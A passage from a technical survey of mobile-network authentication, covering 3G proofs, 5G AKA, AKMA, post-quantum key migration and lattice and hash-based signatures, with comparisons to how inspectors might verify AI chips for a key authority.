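The proof assumes that the functions f1 to f5, together with the two used for resynchronisation, behave like a single *pseudorandom function*, meaning that someone without the key cannot distinguish their results from random numbers. Alt and colleagues first imagine replacing the functions with a huge table of truly random numbers. A vector from this table has no connection with K, so an attacker can only guess. If an attacker did noticeably better against the real functions, the attack could be used to distinguish their results from random numbers, which contradicts the assumption.

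For state-confidentiality, this argument gives an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success:

n × (1/2^k + 1/2^p + 2/2^s + ε)

Here n is the number of subscribers, and k, p and s are the lengths in bits of the SIM key, the operator's key and the counter. The term ε covers the chance that someone can tell the functions from random ones. With six billion subscribers and 128-bit SIM keys, the first term contributes about 1 in 6 × 10^28. The counter has only 48 bits, so its term contributes far more, about 1 in 23,000. But guessing a counter does not let an attacker imitate the card.

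To break soundness, the attacker would have to produce a valid 64-bit MAC for a challenge that the home operator never issued. A single guess has a 1 in 2^64 chance of being right, or about 1 in 18 billion billion.

Alt and colleagues also consider three properties that protect against outsiders, first with honest visited networks and then with some corrupted ones. The table combines all five results.

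| What the attacker tries to do | 3G, all visited networks honest | 3G, some visited networks corrupted | 3G with the visited network's identifier added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn K, the operator's key or a counter (state-confidentiality) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Use more challenges than the home operator issued (soundness) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Answer a network's challenge without the right card | Fails | Fails | Fails |
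| Impersonate a network to a phone | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Learn an honest session's keys | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

The first two rows apply even when the attacker runs the visited network. The two successes in the middle column are Zhang's attack, in which the thief takes over both the vector and its session keys. The table leaves out simple relaying, which none of these versions prevents. In simple relaying, an attacker passes genuine messages between a card and a network.

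The third row is especially relevant to AI chips. Suppose a corrupt inspector gives the chip's owner a batch of vectors, including the expected responses. The owner can program a replica to answer those challenges, but the leaked responses are useless against a second inspector's challenges unless the same challenge happens to occur in both batches. With 128-bit random challenges, the chance that any two out of a billion coincide is less than 1 in 10^20.

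### Why one identifier is enough

Alt and colleagues repair the two failures by adding the visited network's identifier to the inputs of every function. The home operator calculates the MAC in the Chilean vector from K, the counter, RAND, the AMF and the Chilean identifier. When the criminal uses that vector in Madrid, the card calculates the MAC with the Spanish identifier, gets a different result and rejects the challenge, so the phone doesn't send a response as it would in 4G.

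A pseudorandom function gives unrelated results for different inputs, even if the inputs differ only in the network identifier. A thief who collected a million vectors issued to a Chilean network would therefore learn nothing about the values needed to impersonate a Spanish one. The protocol needs no other change, and networks already have identifiers for the areas they serve.

The repair is simpler than Zhang's, because it keeps the counters and the existing sequence of messages. Alt and colleagues also found a type of replay attack on AP-AKA, for which Zhang had published a security proof.

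They require the phone to know where it is, so that it can tell which identifier to expect. A phone can get some idea of its location from its surroundings, such as the other networks in range. An AI chip in a rack has no comparable way of knowing who is testing it and would have to take the inspector's name from the message. Naming the inspector would still stop inspector A from posing as inspector B, but it would not stop someone who stole A's vectors from posing as A.

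### What the counter gives away

The theorem holds up better for the keys than for the card's sequence number. In a paper mainly about quantum attackers, Frixons and colleagues describe an attack on state-confidentiality that also works with ordinary computers. It reveals part of the sequence number, but neither the SIM key nor the operator's key.

The attack builds on the resynchronisation flaw described above, in which an attacker XORs two replies to the same earlier challenge to find which bits of the card's number have changed.

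A visited network can learn more than an eavesdropper, because it supplied the challenges between the two replies and knows how far the card's counter has moved. Suppose the counter has gone up by one and the combined replies give 01111. Adding one to a binary number changes exactly four bits only if the number ended in 0111, so the counter must now end in 1000. It could have gone from 23 to 24 (10111 to 11000) or from 7 to 8 (00111 to 01000). The network has learned the last four bits but not the first, which did not change.

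More bits change over many sessions, so the network can recover more of them. Frixons and colleagues estimate that it can recover about log₂(Δq) + 3 bits, where q is the number of sessions and Δ is the largest step the card accepts. With 1,000 sessions and steps of up to 32, that is about 18 of the 48 bits. The chance of guessing the whole number rises from 1 in 281 trillion to about 1 in 1.1 billion, which is still small but well above the limit Alt and colleagues gave for a single subscriber's counter. The limit for the SIM key does not change.

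The leak mainly affects privacy, and the IETF notes that its effect depends on whether the operator bases its counter on time. If an AI chip's counter went up by one with each vector, one inspector could learn how often others had tested the chip. A key authority could reduce this risk by basing the counter on time or by adopting 3GPP's optional fix for the mask.

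## 2018 to 2026: 5G lets the home operator check the answer too

In 4G, a home operator that sends a vector abroad cannot be certain that its subscriber's card answered the challenge. A dishonest Chilean network could request a vector for a Portuguese subscriber who is at home in Lisbon, throw the vector away and register the subscriber as a visitor. The network name in the vector does not prevent this, because the Chilean network is using its own name. The home operator might then pay roaming charges for calls that nobody made, or send the subscriber's incoming calls and texts to Chile.

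3GPP closed this gap in June 2018, when it published the first full 5G security standard. A recent version is *Security architecture and procedures for 5G system* (2026). The visited network now has to send the phone's answer to the home operator as proof, and the vector it receives no longer contains that answer.

### 5G AKA step by step

The new protocol is 5G AKA (authentication and key agreement). The home operator has a credential store, which holds K, and an authentication server, which communicates with visited networks.

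1. The phone sends its subscriber number in encrypted form. The visited network forwards it to the home operator together with its own network name, and the authentication server checks that the network is entitled to that name.
2. The credential store decrypts the number and generates RAND, AUTN, CK and IK as before. From these it calculates the expected response, XRES\*, and a key called KAUSF. It sends RAND, AUTN, XRES\* and KAUSF to the authentication server.
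3. The authentication server keeps XRES\* and calculates a hash of it, HXRES\*. It sends the visited network RAND, AUTN and HXRES\*, but no session key.
4. The visited network sends RAND and AUTN to the phone. The SIM card makes the same two checks as in 3G and gives the phone RES, CK and IK, from which the phone calculates its response, RES\*.
5. The phone returns RES\*. The visited network hashes it and compares the result with HXRES\*.
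6. The visited network forwards RES\* to the home operator.
7. The authentication server compares RES\* with the XRES\* it kept. It may also reject an answer that arrives too late.
8. If the two values match, the authentication server sends the visited network the session key, KSEAF, and the subscriber's unencrypted number. The visited network may not provide any service until it has the number.

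Basin and colleagues give the formulas for the two new values:

RES\* = KDF(CK ‖ IK, network name, RAND, RES)

HXRES\* = SHA-256(RAND ‖ XRES\*)

SHA-256 is a *hash function*, which condenses any input into a short value from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Suppose the right answer is 4821 and its hash is 93. The visited network receives only 93. When the phone returns 4821, the network hashes it and gets 93, which confirms the answer.

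If the answer had four digits, a dishonest network could hash all 10,000 possibilities until one gave 93. The original response, RES, can be as short as 32 bits, so a laptop could try every 32-bit value within minutes. RES\* resists this search because it also depends on CK and IK, which the visited network never receives.

The Chilean network in the example therefore cannot produce RES\* while the phone is in Lisbon. It could still set up a false base station there, broadcast its own name and relay the challenge, but this takes far more effort than throwing away a vector. The owner of an AI chip could relay challenges in the same way.

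RES\* also depends on the visited network's name, which 4G used only in the session key. But the phone, not the SIM card, adds the name, so someone who has tampered with the phone can calculate RES\* for any network. The owner of an AI chip controls the server around it, so in a chip scheme the circuit that holds the key should do the equivalent calculation.

Hashing also reduces the damage if a corrupt inspector leaks vectors to a chip's owner. An owner who no longer had the real chip could answer the challenges using the expected responses in a 3G vector, but not using hashes alone. However, an owner who still had the chip somewhere else could feed it the leaked challenges before the inspection and record its answers.

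### What 5G AKA costs the visited network

5G AKA no longer lets a visited network request several vectors at once or fetch one for later, and the network gets no session key until the home operator has checked the answer. An outage at the home operator therefore blocks new authentications. An inspector who only wanted to know whether a chip was present would not need a session key, so they could take a batch of hashes to the site and submit the chips' answers afterwards. The key authority would have to allow batches and keep the expected responses until the answers arrived.

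5G also has a second method, EAP-AKA′, in which the visited network relays messages between the phone and the home operator and waits for the home operator's verdict. Phones and visited networks must support both methods, and the home operator chooses between them. If chips were checked using a method like EAP-AKA′, an inspector would have to trust the authority's report of the result. Under a method like 5G AKA, the authority would commit to a hash before the test, and the inspector could check the chip's answer against it.

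### How the home operator uses the proof

3GPP points out that authentication alone cannot stop false registrations. The home operator also has to compare each registration with its record of successful authentications, which lists the subscriber, the time, the method and the visited network's name.

3GPP leaves the details to each operator but suggests two approaches. The home operator could reject a registration unless the network requesting it had recently authenticated the subscriber. It could also vary the check by partner, requiring a new authentication immediately before each registration from networks it distrusts and making no check on those it trusts most. An optional procedure lets the home operator ask a visited network to authenticate a phone again, though the visited network may decline.

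A key authority could keep the same kind of record as evidence of which chips each inspector had tested. An inspector who skipped a visit but reported it as successful would have no answers to submit.

### From K to the session key

5G derives its keys in a longer chain than 4G does.

| Key | Calculated from | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| K | None; the long-term key | SIM card, credential store |
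| CK and IK | K, RAND | SIM card, phone, credential store |
| KAUSF | CK, IK, network name, SQN ⊕ AK | Phone, home operator |
| KSEAF | KAUSF, network name | Phone, home operator and, after a successful check, visited network |
| KAMF | KSEAF, subscriber number, a version parameter | Phone, visited network |

The phone and the visited network derive their encryption and integrity keys from KAMF. The visited network cannot compute KAUSF or K from KSEAF, and it must delete KSEAF as soon as it has derived KAMF.

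The last derivation includes the subscriber number, so the visited network can also check the number that the home operator supplied. If the number is wrong, the network and an honest phone calculate different keys and cannot communicate.

### Testing the protocol with Tamarin

Basin and colleagues analysed the June 2018 standard with Tamarin, a program that searches all possible sequences of messages for one that violates a stated property. They first had to work out 3GPP's goals for the protocol from 722 pages in four documents. To their surprise, 3GPP had not explicitly required the phone and the visited network to agree on the session key, which is the main purpose of such a protocol.

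Their model allows any number of subscribers, visited networks and home operators. The attacker controls the radio link and, depending on the scenario, may also have broken into visited networks or learned some SIM keys. Tamarin treats the cryptographic functions as unbreakable, so it finds only attacks that exploit the order and content of the messages. The proof by Alt and colleagues complements this approach by covering the cryptographic functions of the older generations.

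A *lemma* is a statement for Tamarin to prove or refute, such as "Whenever the home operator accepts a session, the subscriber's phone took part in that session." For each property, Basin and colleagues looked for a set of conditions under which it holds. They then showed that every condition was necessary by removing the conditions one at a time and having Tamarin find an attack each time. This required 124 lemmas. The researchers spent several person-months writing instructions to guide Tamarin's search, and Tamarin then processed the lemmas in about five hours.

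The table shows the main results for the session key.

| Who draws the conclusion | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Home operator | The subscriber's phone took part in this session, under this visited network's name | K is secret |
| Phone | The home operator approved this session with this visited network | K is secret; the phone has seen the network use the right session key |
| Visited network | The phone has the same session key | K is secret; the link to the home operator is secure and cannot mix up replies |
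| Phone | The visited network has the same session key | K is secret; the link between the operators is secure and cannot mix up replies; the phone has seen the network use the right session key |

The home operator's conclusion that the SIM answered is the most reliable, because it holds even if the visited network is corrupt. A key authority could likewise be sure, without trusting the inspector, that a chip had answered. The inspector's own conclusion would depend on a secure link to the authority.

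Tamarin found no way for an attacker to learn K through the protocol, even with control of the visited networks. But anyone who obtains K can calculate every past and future session key for that card, so an eavesdropper can store encrypted calls for years and decrypt them once K leaks. Protocols with *forward secrecy* prevent this, usually by having both sides create new public-key pairs for each session. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild, who analysed 5G AKA at the same time, considered it "wholly inadequate in 2018" to rely only on symmetric cryptography.

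An inspector who used the session key to collect confidential data, such as records of what a chip had been running, would face the same risk. Testing only for the chip's presence would leave no old messages to protect.

### A bill for the wrong subscriber

Basin and colleagues found that two simultaneous sessions could lead a visited network to bill the wrong person. In the June 2018 version, the home operator sent the session key with the challenge and the subscriber's number only after the final check. If an attacker and a victim authenticated at the same time and the final replies got swapped, the visited network would link the attacker's session key to the victim's number. The attacker could then make calls at the victim's expense.

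An earlier draft sent the subscriber's number with the challenge, which ruled out this attack. 3GPP changed this in March 2018, which improved privacy but made billing less secure. It apparently wanted to stop a dishonest network from learning a subscriber's number without first proving that the subscriber was there.

In the current standard, the session key and the number arrive together in the final reply. If two replies get swapped, the visited network receives the victim's key along with the victim's number, and the attacker's phone cannot use that key.

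Basin and colleagues also criticised 3GPP for not clearly requiring *key confirmation*, in which the phone sees the network use the right session key before relying on it. Without this step, a false base station can pass for a real network until the phone tries to communicate securely. The current standard requires this step. The visited network must send a message protected with the new keys, and the phone treats authentication as successful only when that message arrives.

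Both research teams proposed another repair, adding the visited network's name to the MAC in AUTN, and checked it with Tamarin. Alt and colleagues had recommended a similar change for 3G. 3GPP has not adopted the teams' repair.

Basin and colleagues also question whether 5G still needs sequence numbers. The original reasons for them largely no longer apply, because a 5G card can generate the random numbers it needs to encrypt its identity, and the home operator now takes part in every check. An AI chip could also send its own random number to show that a challenge was fresh, provided the inspector had a live connection to the authority.

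### Confusion inside the home operator

Cremers and Dehnel-Wild modelled the home operator's authentication server and credential store separately, whereas Basin and colleagues had treated the home operator as a single party. The separate modelling revealed an attack in a December 2017 draft of the 5G standard, similar to the one Tsay and Mjølsnes had found between operators in 2012.

The attacker records the encrypted number that a victim's phone sends by radio and later replays it to a visited network. At almost the same moment, the attacker starts a second session with a SIM card whose key they have extracted. The authentication server then has two requests open with the credential store. The store's replies do not identify the subscriber, so the server may attach the attacker's vector to the victim's session. The attacker can then calculate the session key from that vector and impersonate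 the victim.

The attack depends on timing and does not always work. It does not let the attacker decrypt the victim's own calls. But according to *5G AKA draft vulnerability*, the researchers' report to 3GPP, the attacker needs no privileged access to any network.

Cremers and Dehnel-Wild proposed that the authentication server put a new random number in each request and that the credential store repeat it in the reply. The server has to choose this number because, if the phone chose it, an attacker could use the same number in both sessions and cause the confusion deliberately.

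Some members of 3GPP's security group replied that equipment makers could solve the problem without a change to the standard. The group as a whole accepted that the confusion could arise and asked the engineers responsible for the core network how they would prevent it. In the current standard, when a request contains an encrypted subscriber number, the credential store includes the decrypted number in its reply.

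This prevents confusion between two subscribers, but as Cremers and Dehnel-Wild had warned, a subscriber number cannot distinguish two sessions of the same subscriber. free5GC, an open-source 5G core, had a bug of this kind. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55784* (2026), free5GC's authentication server stored only one session per subscriber, so an attacker with access to the server could overwrite a genuine session and make the phone's correct answer fail. An authority for AI chips should therefore give every test its own number, even when the test names the chip.

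Cremers and Dehnel-Wild also found that an attacker who can read either of two supposedly secure links, the one between the operators or the one inside the home operator, can impersonate a network to a phone. They warn that a government that taps one of these links for lawful interception would gain the same ability. Similarly, a state that demanded a copy of all messages between a key authority and its inspectors could use them to impersonate an inspector to a chip.

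### Tracing a phone by its error messages

Basin and colleagues reported an attack on privacy that reveals when a particular phone is nearby, even if the attacker doesn't know its number. The attacker records a challenge sent to that phone and later replays it to every phone in the area. The original phone returns an error for an old sequence number, while all the others return an error for a wrong MAC.

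*It Takes a Village* (2025), a paper on formal specifications, calls this attack fairly simple and notes that the GSMA added the research to its mobile security hall of fame in 2018. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) reports that the weakness was still there in 2025. It tests five inexpensive remedies and finds that the most promising are those in which the phone contributes its own random number. A data centre's owner would probably mind less than a phone user if outsiders could recognise one of its chips, but using the same error message for both failures would prevent this.

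### Keys for outside applications

In the systems described so far, another mobile network checks the phone. 3GPP has also designed two systems that let an outside company, such as a bank, authenticate a phone through its SIM key. These are the closest existing parallel to an inspector who does not help run the key authority.

The older one is the Generic Bootstrapping Architecture (GBA), which dates from the 3G era. A server at the home operator uses an authentication vector to run a separate challenge and response with the phone over the internet. The phone and the server combine CK and IK into a base key and derive a different key from it for each application. The application then collects its key from the home operator. 3GPP still provides a service in 5G for supplying GBA with vectors, but there is little public information on how widely companies use it.

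5G added a simpler system called Authentication and Key Management for Applications (AKMA). Its first specification, ETSI's *Authentication and Key Management for Applications (AKMA) based on 3GPP credentials* (2020), appeared in July 2020. AKMA needs no extra challenge, because it starts from KAUSF, the key that the phone and the home operator already share after 5G authentication. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AKMA+*, describe how it works:

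1. The phone and the home operator's authentication server each derive an anchor key, KAKMA, and a temporary identifier for it from KAUSF.
2. The authentication server passes both to the *anchor function*, a separate server at the home operator.
3. The phone contacts the bank and sends it the identifier, which also names the home operator.
4. The bank sends the identifier and its own name to the anchor function. Because the bank is outside the operator's network, a gateway first checks that it may use the service.
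5. The anchor function derives an application key, KAF, from KAKMA and the bank's name. It sends KAF to the bank with an expiry time.
6. The phone derives KAF too, and the two sides use it to protect their connection.

The bank never receives KAKMA, KAUSF or K. A shop that uses the same service gets a different key because its name is different, so it cannot use that key to impersonate the phone to the bank.

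An inspector in the bank's place would receive a temporary key for one chip instead of a list of challenges. Until the key expired, the inspector could invent new challenges and check the answers without contacting the authority again. However, the inspector could also calculate the chip's answers, which the hash in 5G AKA prevents. A corrupt inspector could fake a test, or give the key to the chip's owner, who could load it into a replica. The authority would have to choose between letting inspectors work independently and having proof that they ran the tests.

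### Weaknesses and use of AKMA

The anchor function is AKMA's most sensitive part because it can calculate every application key. Whoever controls it can read the traffic between phones and applications. It belongs to the home operator but is outside the 5G core, and Yang and colleagues argue that it deserves less trust than the core's servers. They also criticise AKMA for reusing application keys across sessions, lacking forward secrecy and revealing identifiers that applications can use to track users.

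Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Privacy-Enhanced AKMA for Multi-Access Edge Computing Mobility* reports a new spoofing attack, which its authors disclosed to a 3GPP delegate with a fix. *A Systematic Study of Practical & Formal Privacy in the 5G AKMA* finds many privacy failings and proposes a small patch.

Yang and colleagues designed a replacement, AKMA+, that keeps 3GPP's message formats and adds about 2 to 78 milliseconds of computing time per session. They verified it with Tamarin, but Li, Chen and Zhang (2025) then found two critical vulnerabilities in it. *E2E-AKMA*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, explains that an attacker who has taken over the anchor function can still impersonate users.

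Their own solution protects applications from a compromised key holder by returning to public-key signatures, which symmetric authentication was supposed to make unnecessary. It divides a private signing key between the phone and the anchor function, so that neither can sign alone. The application stores the matching public key when the user registers and checks an ordinary signature at each login. A login takes 464 milliseconds, 9.4% longer than with standard AKMA.

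AKMA may also be least useful where a foreign inspector would need it. According to Yang and colleagues, the July 2024 version requires an application to switch off its service and encryption for a phone when the home operator detects that it is roaming.

Accounts of AKMA's adoption differ. Yang and colleagues write that Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei are building it into their equipment, that AT&T and Verizon are deploying networks with it, and that Apple and Samsung are adding support to their phones. But they also describe AKMA as not yet fully mature, and Li and colleagues describe its integration into 5G as planned. Barschel and Duparc note in *5G AKMA lacks resilience* that few researchers have studied AKMA's security. Public evidence of applications that depend on AKMA is hard to find.

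## 2019 to 2026: what quantum computers would break, and what would replace it

Authentication in 5G, as in 3G, starts from a 128-bit SIM key. In 2019, Mitchell, of Royal Holloway, University of London, worked out what an attacker with a large quantum computer could do to that key.

The attacker needs one recording of a successful authentication, containing the challenge RAND and the phone's answer RES\*. Apart from K, everything that goes into the answer is public, so the attacker can test any guess at K by calculating the answer it would produce and comparing that with the recording. An ordinary computer would have to try about 2^128 keys, but a quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would need only about 2^64 steps. Keeping the functions f1 to f5 secret gives an operator little protection, because a determined attacker can learn them by taking a SIM card apart.

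With K, the attacker can tamper with the card's traffic, clone the card, or decrypt any call they recorded along with the preceding RAND. Each additional card takes another 2^64 steps to break, so Mitchell expected attacks on at most a few valuable targets in the medium term.

An operator could lose that protection if, instead of storing millions of random keys, it calculates each one from a single master key and the card's number, as some payment card issuers have done. A guess at the master key is as easy to test against one recorded answer as a guess at a single SIM key, so one search would yield every SIM key the operator has issued. Mitchell did not know whether any operator does this, but advised any that do to move to a 256-bit master key as soon as practical. An authority responsible for millions of AI chips would be tempted to derive its keys the same way.

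### A longer SIM key

Mitchell's main remedy is a 256-bit K, which lengthens Grover's search to about 2^128 steps. Like changing the functions f1 to f5, this affects only the operator's own database and its new cards, and the operator can keep serving the old cards. The challenges and answers stay the same length, and the new cards are also safer on 3G and 4G. The TUAK functions already accept 256-bit keys.

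The temporary keys would then be the easiest target. 5G derives 256-bit session keys but cuts them to 128 bits before encrypting radio traffic, so an attacker with a quantum computer could still find a key in 2^64 steps, and that key might last a few hours. Mitchell doubted that this would be worth the effort. Longer radio keys would require new phones and network equipment but no further change to the SIM, because the CK and IK it produces already total 256 bits.

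### The case that 128 bits is enough

Mitchell counted conservatively, treating a 128-bit key under quantum attack as no better than a 64-bit key today. In practice, the 2^64 steps have to run one after another, and each involves running the authentication functions on a quantum computer. Even at a generous billion steps a second, the search would take about 585 years. Splitting the keys evenly among 10,000 machines would shorten the search only by a factor of 100, to almost six years, because the number of steps in Grover's algorithm grows with the square root of the number of keys.

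In *Migrating telecom to quantum-resistant cryptography on a global scale* (2026), written for Ericsson, Mattsson, Thormarker and colleagues say that the 128-bit symmetric cryptography in mobile networks will remain secure. They point out that NIST, the American standards institute, measures the security of its new public-key algorithms against symmetric ciphers. The lowest of its five security categories requires an algorithm to be at least as hard to break as a cipher with a 128-bit key. Anyone who rejects 128-bit SIM keys as too weak should therefore also reject the new algorithms in that category.

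Government agencies are more cautious. A draft contribution to 3GPP's study of the subject says quantum computers do not affect symmetric cryptography in practice, but that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and its EU counterpart, ENISA, still encourage longer keys.

The arithmetic supports Ericsson's view. The dispute matters mostly for the billions of SIM cards already in use, since a longer key adds almost no cost to a new device. The designer of a new AI chip could choose 256-bit keys, as Petrie does for the symmetric circuits in his licensing scheme.

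### A proof against quantum attackers

A long key is of little use if an attacker can bypass it by manipulating the messages. Frixons and colleagues proved that the 3G protocol, which 4G and 5G build on, withstands quantum attackers as long as its symmetric functions do.

They extended the proof by Alt and colleagues, which covered ordinary computers, to a model in which the attacker, phones and networks all have quantum computers. The attacker can also send messages in *superposition*, which combine many possible challenges at once. Today's phones accept only ordinary messages, so a real attacker has fewer options than the proof allows for.

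The argument follows the earlier proof and leaves the attacker hoping for a repeated challenge or a lucky guess. The chance of impersonating a SIM card is at most

(q + v)²/2^r + q/2^m + ε

where q is the number of sessions, v the number of extra vectors taken from corrupted networks, r the length of the challenge in bits and m the length of the answer. The term ε covers any weakness in the functions. With a billion sessions, a billion stolen vectors and 128-bit challenges, the first term is about 1 in 10^20. With 64-bit answers, the second is about 1 in 18 billion.

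Frixons and colleagues then examined the two standard sets of functions, Milenage and TUAK. They found an attack on Milenage that takes only about 2^40 computations, but it requires the attacker to feed Milenage superpositions they choose, which the protocol does not allow. They proved that Milenage, as the protocol uses it, is safe if its underlying cipher, AES, is safe. For TUAK they reached a similar result that depends on its Keccak core. They concluded that both sets are secure against quantum attackers when used with 256-bit keys.

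The proof does not rule out Zhang's attack with stolen vectors. It also assumes that nobody can read or alter messages between the home operator and the visited network. Operators protect those messages with public-key cryptography, which a quantum computer could break.

### Where mobile networks depend on public keys

According to *Post-Quantum Cryptography in the 5G Core* (2025), 5G is particularly vulnerable to quantum attacks because it uses public-key certificates, whereas earlier generations relied mostly on the secret in the SIM. The table lists the main places where mobile networks now use public keys.

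| Use | What the public keys protect | What a quantum attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed subscriber numbers | The number a 5G phone sends by radio | Identify every subscriber of an operator, including in old recordings |
| eSIM download | A new subscription, including K, on its way to a chip built into the phone | Read K from a recorded download, or pose as the operator's server |
| Links between operators | Vectors, session keys and the identity of the network requesting them | Read old session keys, or pose as a visited network and request vectors |
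| Links inside an operator's core network | Messages between its own servers | Read or change those messages |

An operator's 5G SIM cards contain the public key for concealing subscriber numbers, so anyone with a card can obtain it. Mitchell notes that calculating the matching private key once could expose millions of subscribers. He does not consider this a catastrophe, because it would only return their privacy to the level of 4G.

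eSIM download is a more serious problem because the operator sends K itself over the internet. An attacker who recorded the download could recover a 256-bit K as easily as a 128-bit one by breaking the public-key exchange that protects it. The makers of AI chips could avoid this by installing each key in the factory.

Someone who records session keys on the links between operators today can use them years later to decrypt recorded calls, but an attacker who forges a network's identity on those links needs a working quantum computer at the time. Mitchell makes the same distinction more generally, saying that methods that only verify messages are safe if their users replace them in time, but encrypted data with long-term value is already at risk.

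A simple test of whether an AI chip is present would leave nothing worth decrypting later. The main risk would be that someone who could break the link's cryptography at the time of the test might pose as an inspector and obtain fresh authentication vectors.

Shared symmetric keys could also protect these links. Mattsson and colleagues reject this for telecoms because setting up a key between every two machines that need to communicate is a major effort. If a thousand operators all dealt with one another, they would need almost 500,000 keys, one for each pair. A key authority with 50 inspectors would need only 50 keys, so the objection is much weaker there.

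### How operators are replacing public keys

Most of the replacement work centres on ML-KEM, a *key encapsulation mechanism* that NIST standardised in August 2024. The sender uses the recipient's public key to produce a random secret and a scrambled version of it, which only the recipient's private key can unscramble. Many systems combine ML-KEM with an older method in a *hybrid* exchange, so the connection stays secret as long as either method remains unbroken. A draft study of the transition (3GPP, 2026) cites a report that more than 40% of requests to secure websites already use post-quantum cryptography.

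Old network equipment often cannot run the new algorithms. For such systems, the GSMA's guidance suggests upgrading the components that can be upgraded, or sending the traffic through a quantum-safe tunnel. Verma (2026), in *Post-Quantum Migration in Brownfield 5G Core Networks*, tested the second approach by placing a pair of intermediary programs between two servers of an open-source 5G core, without changing the servers' own code. In 120 trials, the hybrid exchange raised the median time for one server to register with the other from 23.0 to 26.4 milliseconds. Verma could switch back to the old method without disrupting the service.

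The result is encouraging for operators, although the whole network ran on one laptop. The short connections between the intermediaries and the servers had no encryption. The intermediaries also still identified themselves with an older signature method, so the test covers the danger of recorded traffic but not of forged identities.

Other organisations maintain most of the public-key protocols in mobile networks, but 3GPP itself has to replace the method for concealing subscriber numbers. Its February 2026 draft contains 16 proposals. Most use ML-KEM, alone or in a hybrid, and *QORE* (2025) describes a research design of this kind. Three proposals use symmetric keys instead, which is awkward because a home operator cannot look up a card's own key until it knows whose card it is.

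Governments generally want the most important systems to migrate to post-quantum cryptography by about 2030 and the rest by about 2035. This leaves little time for mobile networks, because 3GPP expects to freeze its Release 20 specifications in mid-2027 and to complete Release 21 in early 2029 at the earliest, and manufacturers must then build and test equipment. Replacing a system of certificates often takes a decade or more.

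In April 2026, 3GPP's security group was discussing when to start writing binding specifications. In its letter to the IETF, *LS on Post-Quantum Cryptography RFCs* (2026), the group asked for finished internet standards because drafts can expire or change without approval. The IETF has since published one of those standards, RFC 10024, which defines the hybrid exchange that Verma used.

Work on longer symmetric keys is further along. In 2024, 3GPP was studying how 256-bit algorithms would affect the chain of session keys and the authentication procedure (3GPP, *TR 33.700-41*). *3GPP Publishes Specifications for New High-Performance 256-Bit Algorithms* (Mattsson, May 2026) announced the finished specifications for radio traffic, which use the ciphers SNOW 5G, AES-256 and ZUC-256. Mattsson and colleagues expect 6G, due around 2030, to use such algorithms for their speed rather than for protection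 against quantum computers, and to offer a post-quantum alternative wherever it uses public keys.

Nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to break current public keys. Mattsson and colleagues describe the gap between today's quantum computers and such a machine as very large but shrinking. They cite a 2024 estimate by the German security agency BSI that one would probably exist within 16 years.

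### Signatures from equations with errors

An inspector who could check a quantum-resistant signature would not need one-time challenges from a key authority. NIST has standardised two general-purpose signature methods of this kind, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA.

ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small errors. Suppose a chip's secret is x = 2 and y = 3. If its public key were the equations 5x + 7y = 31 and 8x + 3y = 25, anyone could find the secret with school algebra. The chip therefore changes the results slightly, to 32 and 24. Solving the equations now gives x ≈ 1.76 and y ≈ 3.32.

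With two unknowns, rounding still reveals 2 and 3. But ML-DSA has more than a thousand unknowns, and its numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so the errors make rounding fail. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve these equations, even with a quantum computer. Cryptographers call the method *lattice-based* because the problem amounts to finding a particular point near a regular grid, or lattice, in many dimensions.

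Call the secret numbers s, the coefficients A and the small errors e. The public key consists of A and t = A·s + e. In simplified form, signing works as follows:

1. The chip picks a random mask y and calculates A·y. It rounds the result and hashes it together with the message to obtain a value c.
2. The chip calculates z = y + c·s and sends z and c as the signature. The mask hides the secret. If a particular z would give away something about s, the chip discards it and starts again.
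3. The inspector calculates A·z − c·t, which equals A·y − c·e. The difference from A·y is so small that it disappears in rounding. The inspector hashes the rounded result with the message and accepts the signature if the hash equals c and the numbers in z are small enough.

As with RSA, the inspector needs only the public key, here A and t.

The table gives Mattsson and colleagues' figures for several signature methods. The first two are widely used today, and a quantum computer could break both.

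| Method | Relies on | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signatures per second | Checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | Elliptic curves | 32 | 64 | 27,000 | 10,000 |
| RSA-3072 | Factoring | 384 | 384 | 300 | 33,000 |
| ML-DSA-65 | Lattices | 1,952 | 3,309 | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| FN-DSA-512 | Lattices | 897 | 666 | 7,000 | 46,000 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash function | 32 | 7,856 | 3 | 1,400 |
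| SLH-DSA-128f | Hash function | 32 | 17,088 | 50 | 600 |

An ML-DSA-65 signature is about 50 times the size of an ECDSA one, but this would make little difference to an inspector, because signatures from 10,000 chips would take up only about 33 megabytes. FN-DSA, which NIST has yet to finalise, has much shorter signatures, but it uses floating-point arithmetic, which makes it harder to keep the chip's timing from revealing the key.

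### Signatures from a hash function

Hash-based signatures avoid lattices altogether. They need only a hash function that nobody can feasibly reverse.

To prepare to sign one byte, a chip picks a secret random number, hashes it 255 times in a row and publishes the final value. To sign the byte 200, it reveals the value after 200 hashes. The inspector hashes that value another 55 times and checks that the result matches the published one. A forger could hash the revealed value once more to sign 201, but could not reverse the hash to sign 199.

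The chip also signs a checksum that falls when any byte of the message rises, so that a forger can't sign a larger byte just by hashing forwards. Changing a byte from 200 to 201 would then require the forger to reverse one of the checksum's hashes. A 32-byte message hash needs 32 of these chains, plus two for the checksum.

A set of chains can safely sign only once, because a second signature would reveal earlier values on some of them. The Leighton–Micali signature scheme (LMS) therefore prepares many sets and combines their public values in a tree. It hashes the values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value remains, which is the public key. With 1,024 sets the tree has ten levels, and each signature includes the ten neighbouring hashes that the inspector needs to recalculate the public key. In a common configuration the signature is 1,452 bytes, less than half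 the size of an ML-DSA-65 signature.

The chip must keep an exact record of which sets it has used. If a mobile operator restores an old copy of its counter, the worst result is a rejected challenge and a resynchronisation. But if an LMS signer restores an old copy of its record, it may use a set twice, which can allow someone to forge its signature. Mattsson and colleagues report that this record-keeping has proved particularly difficult to implement. A chip with 1,024 sets would also run out after 1,024 tests.

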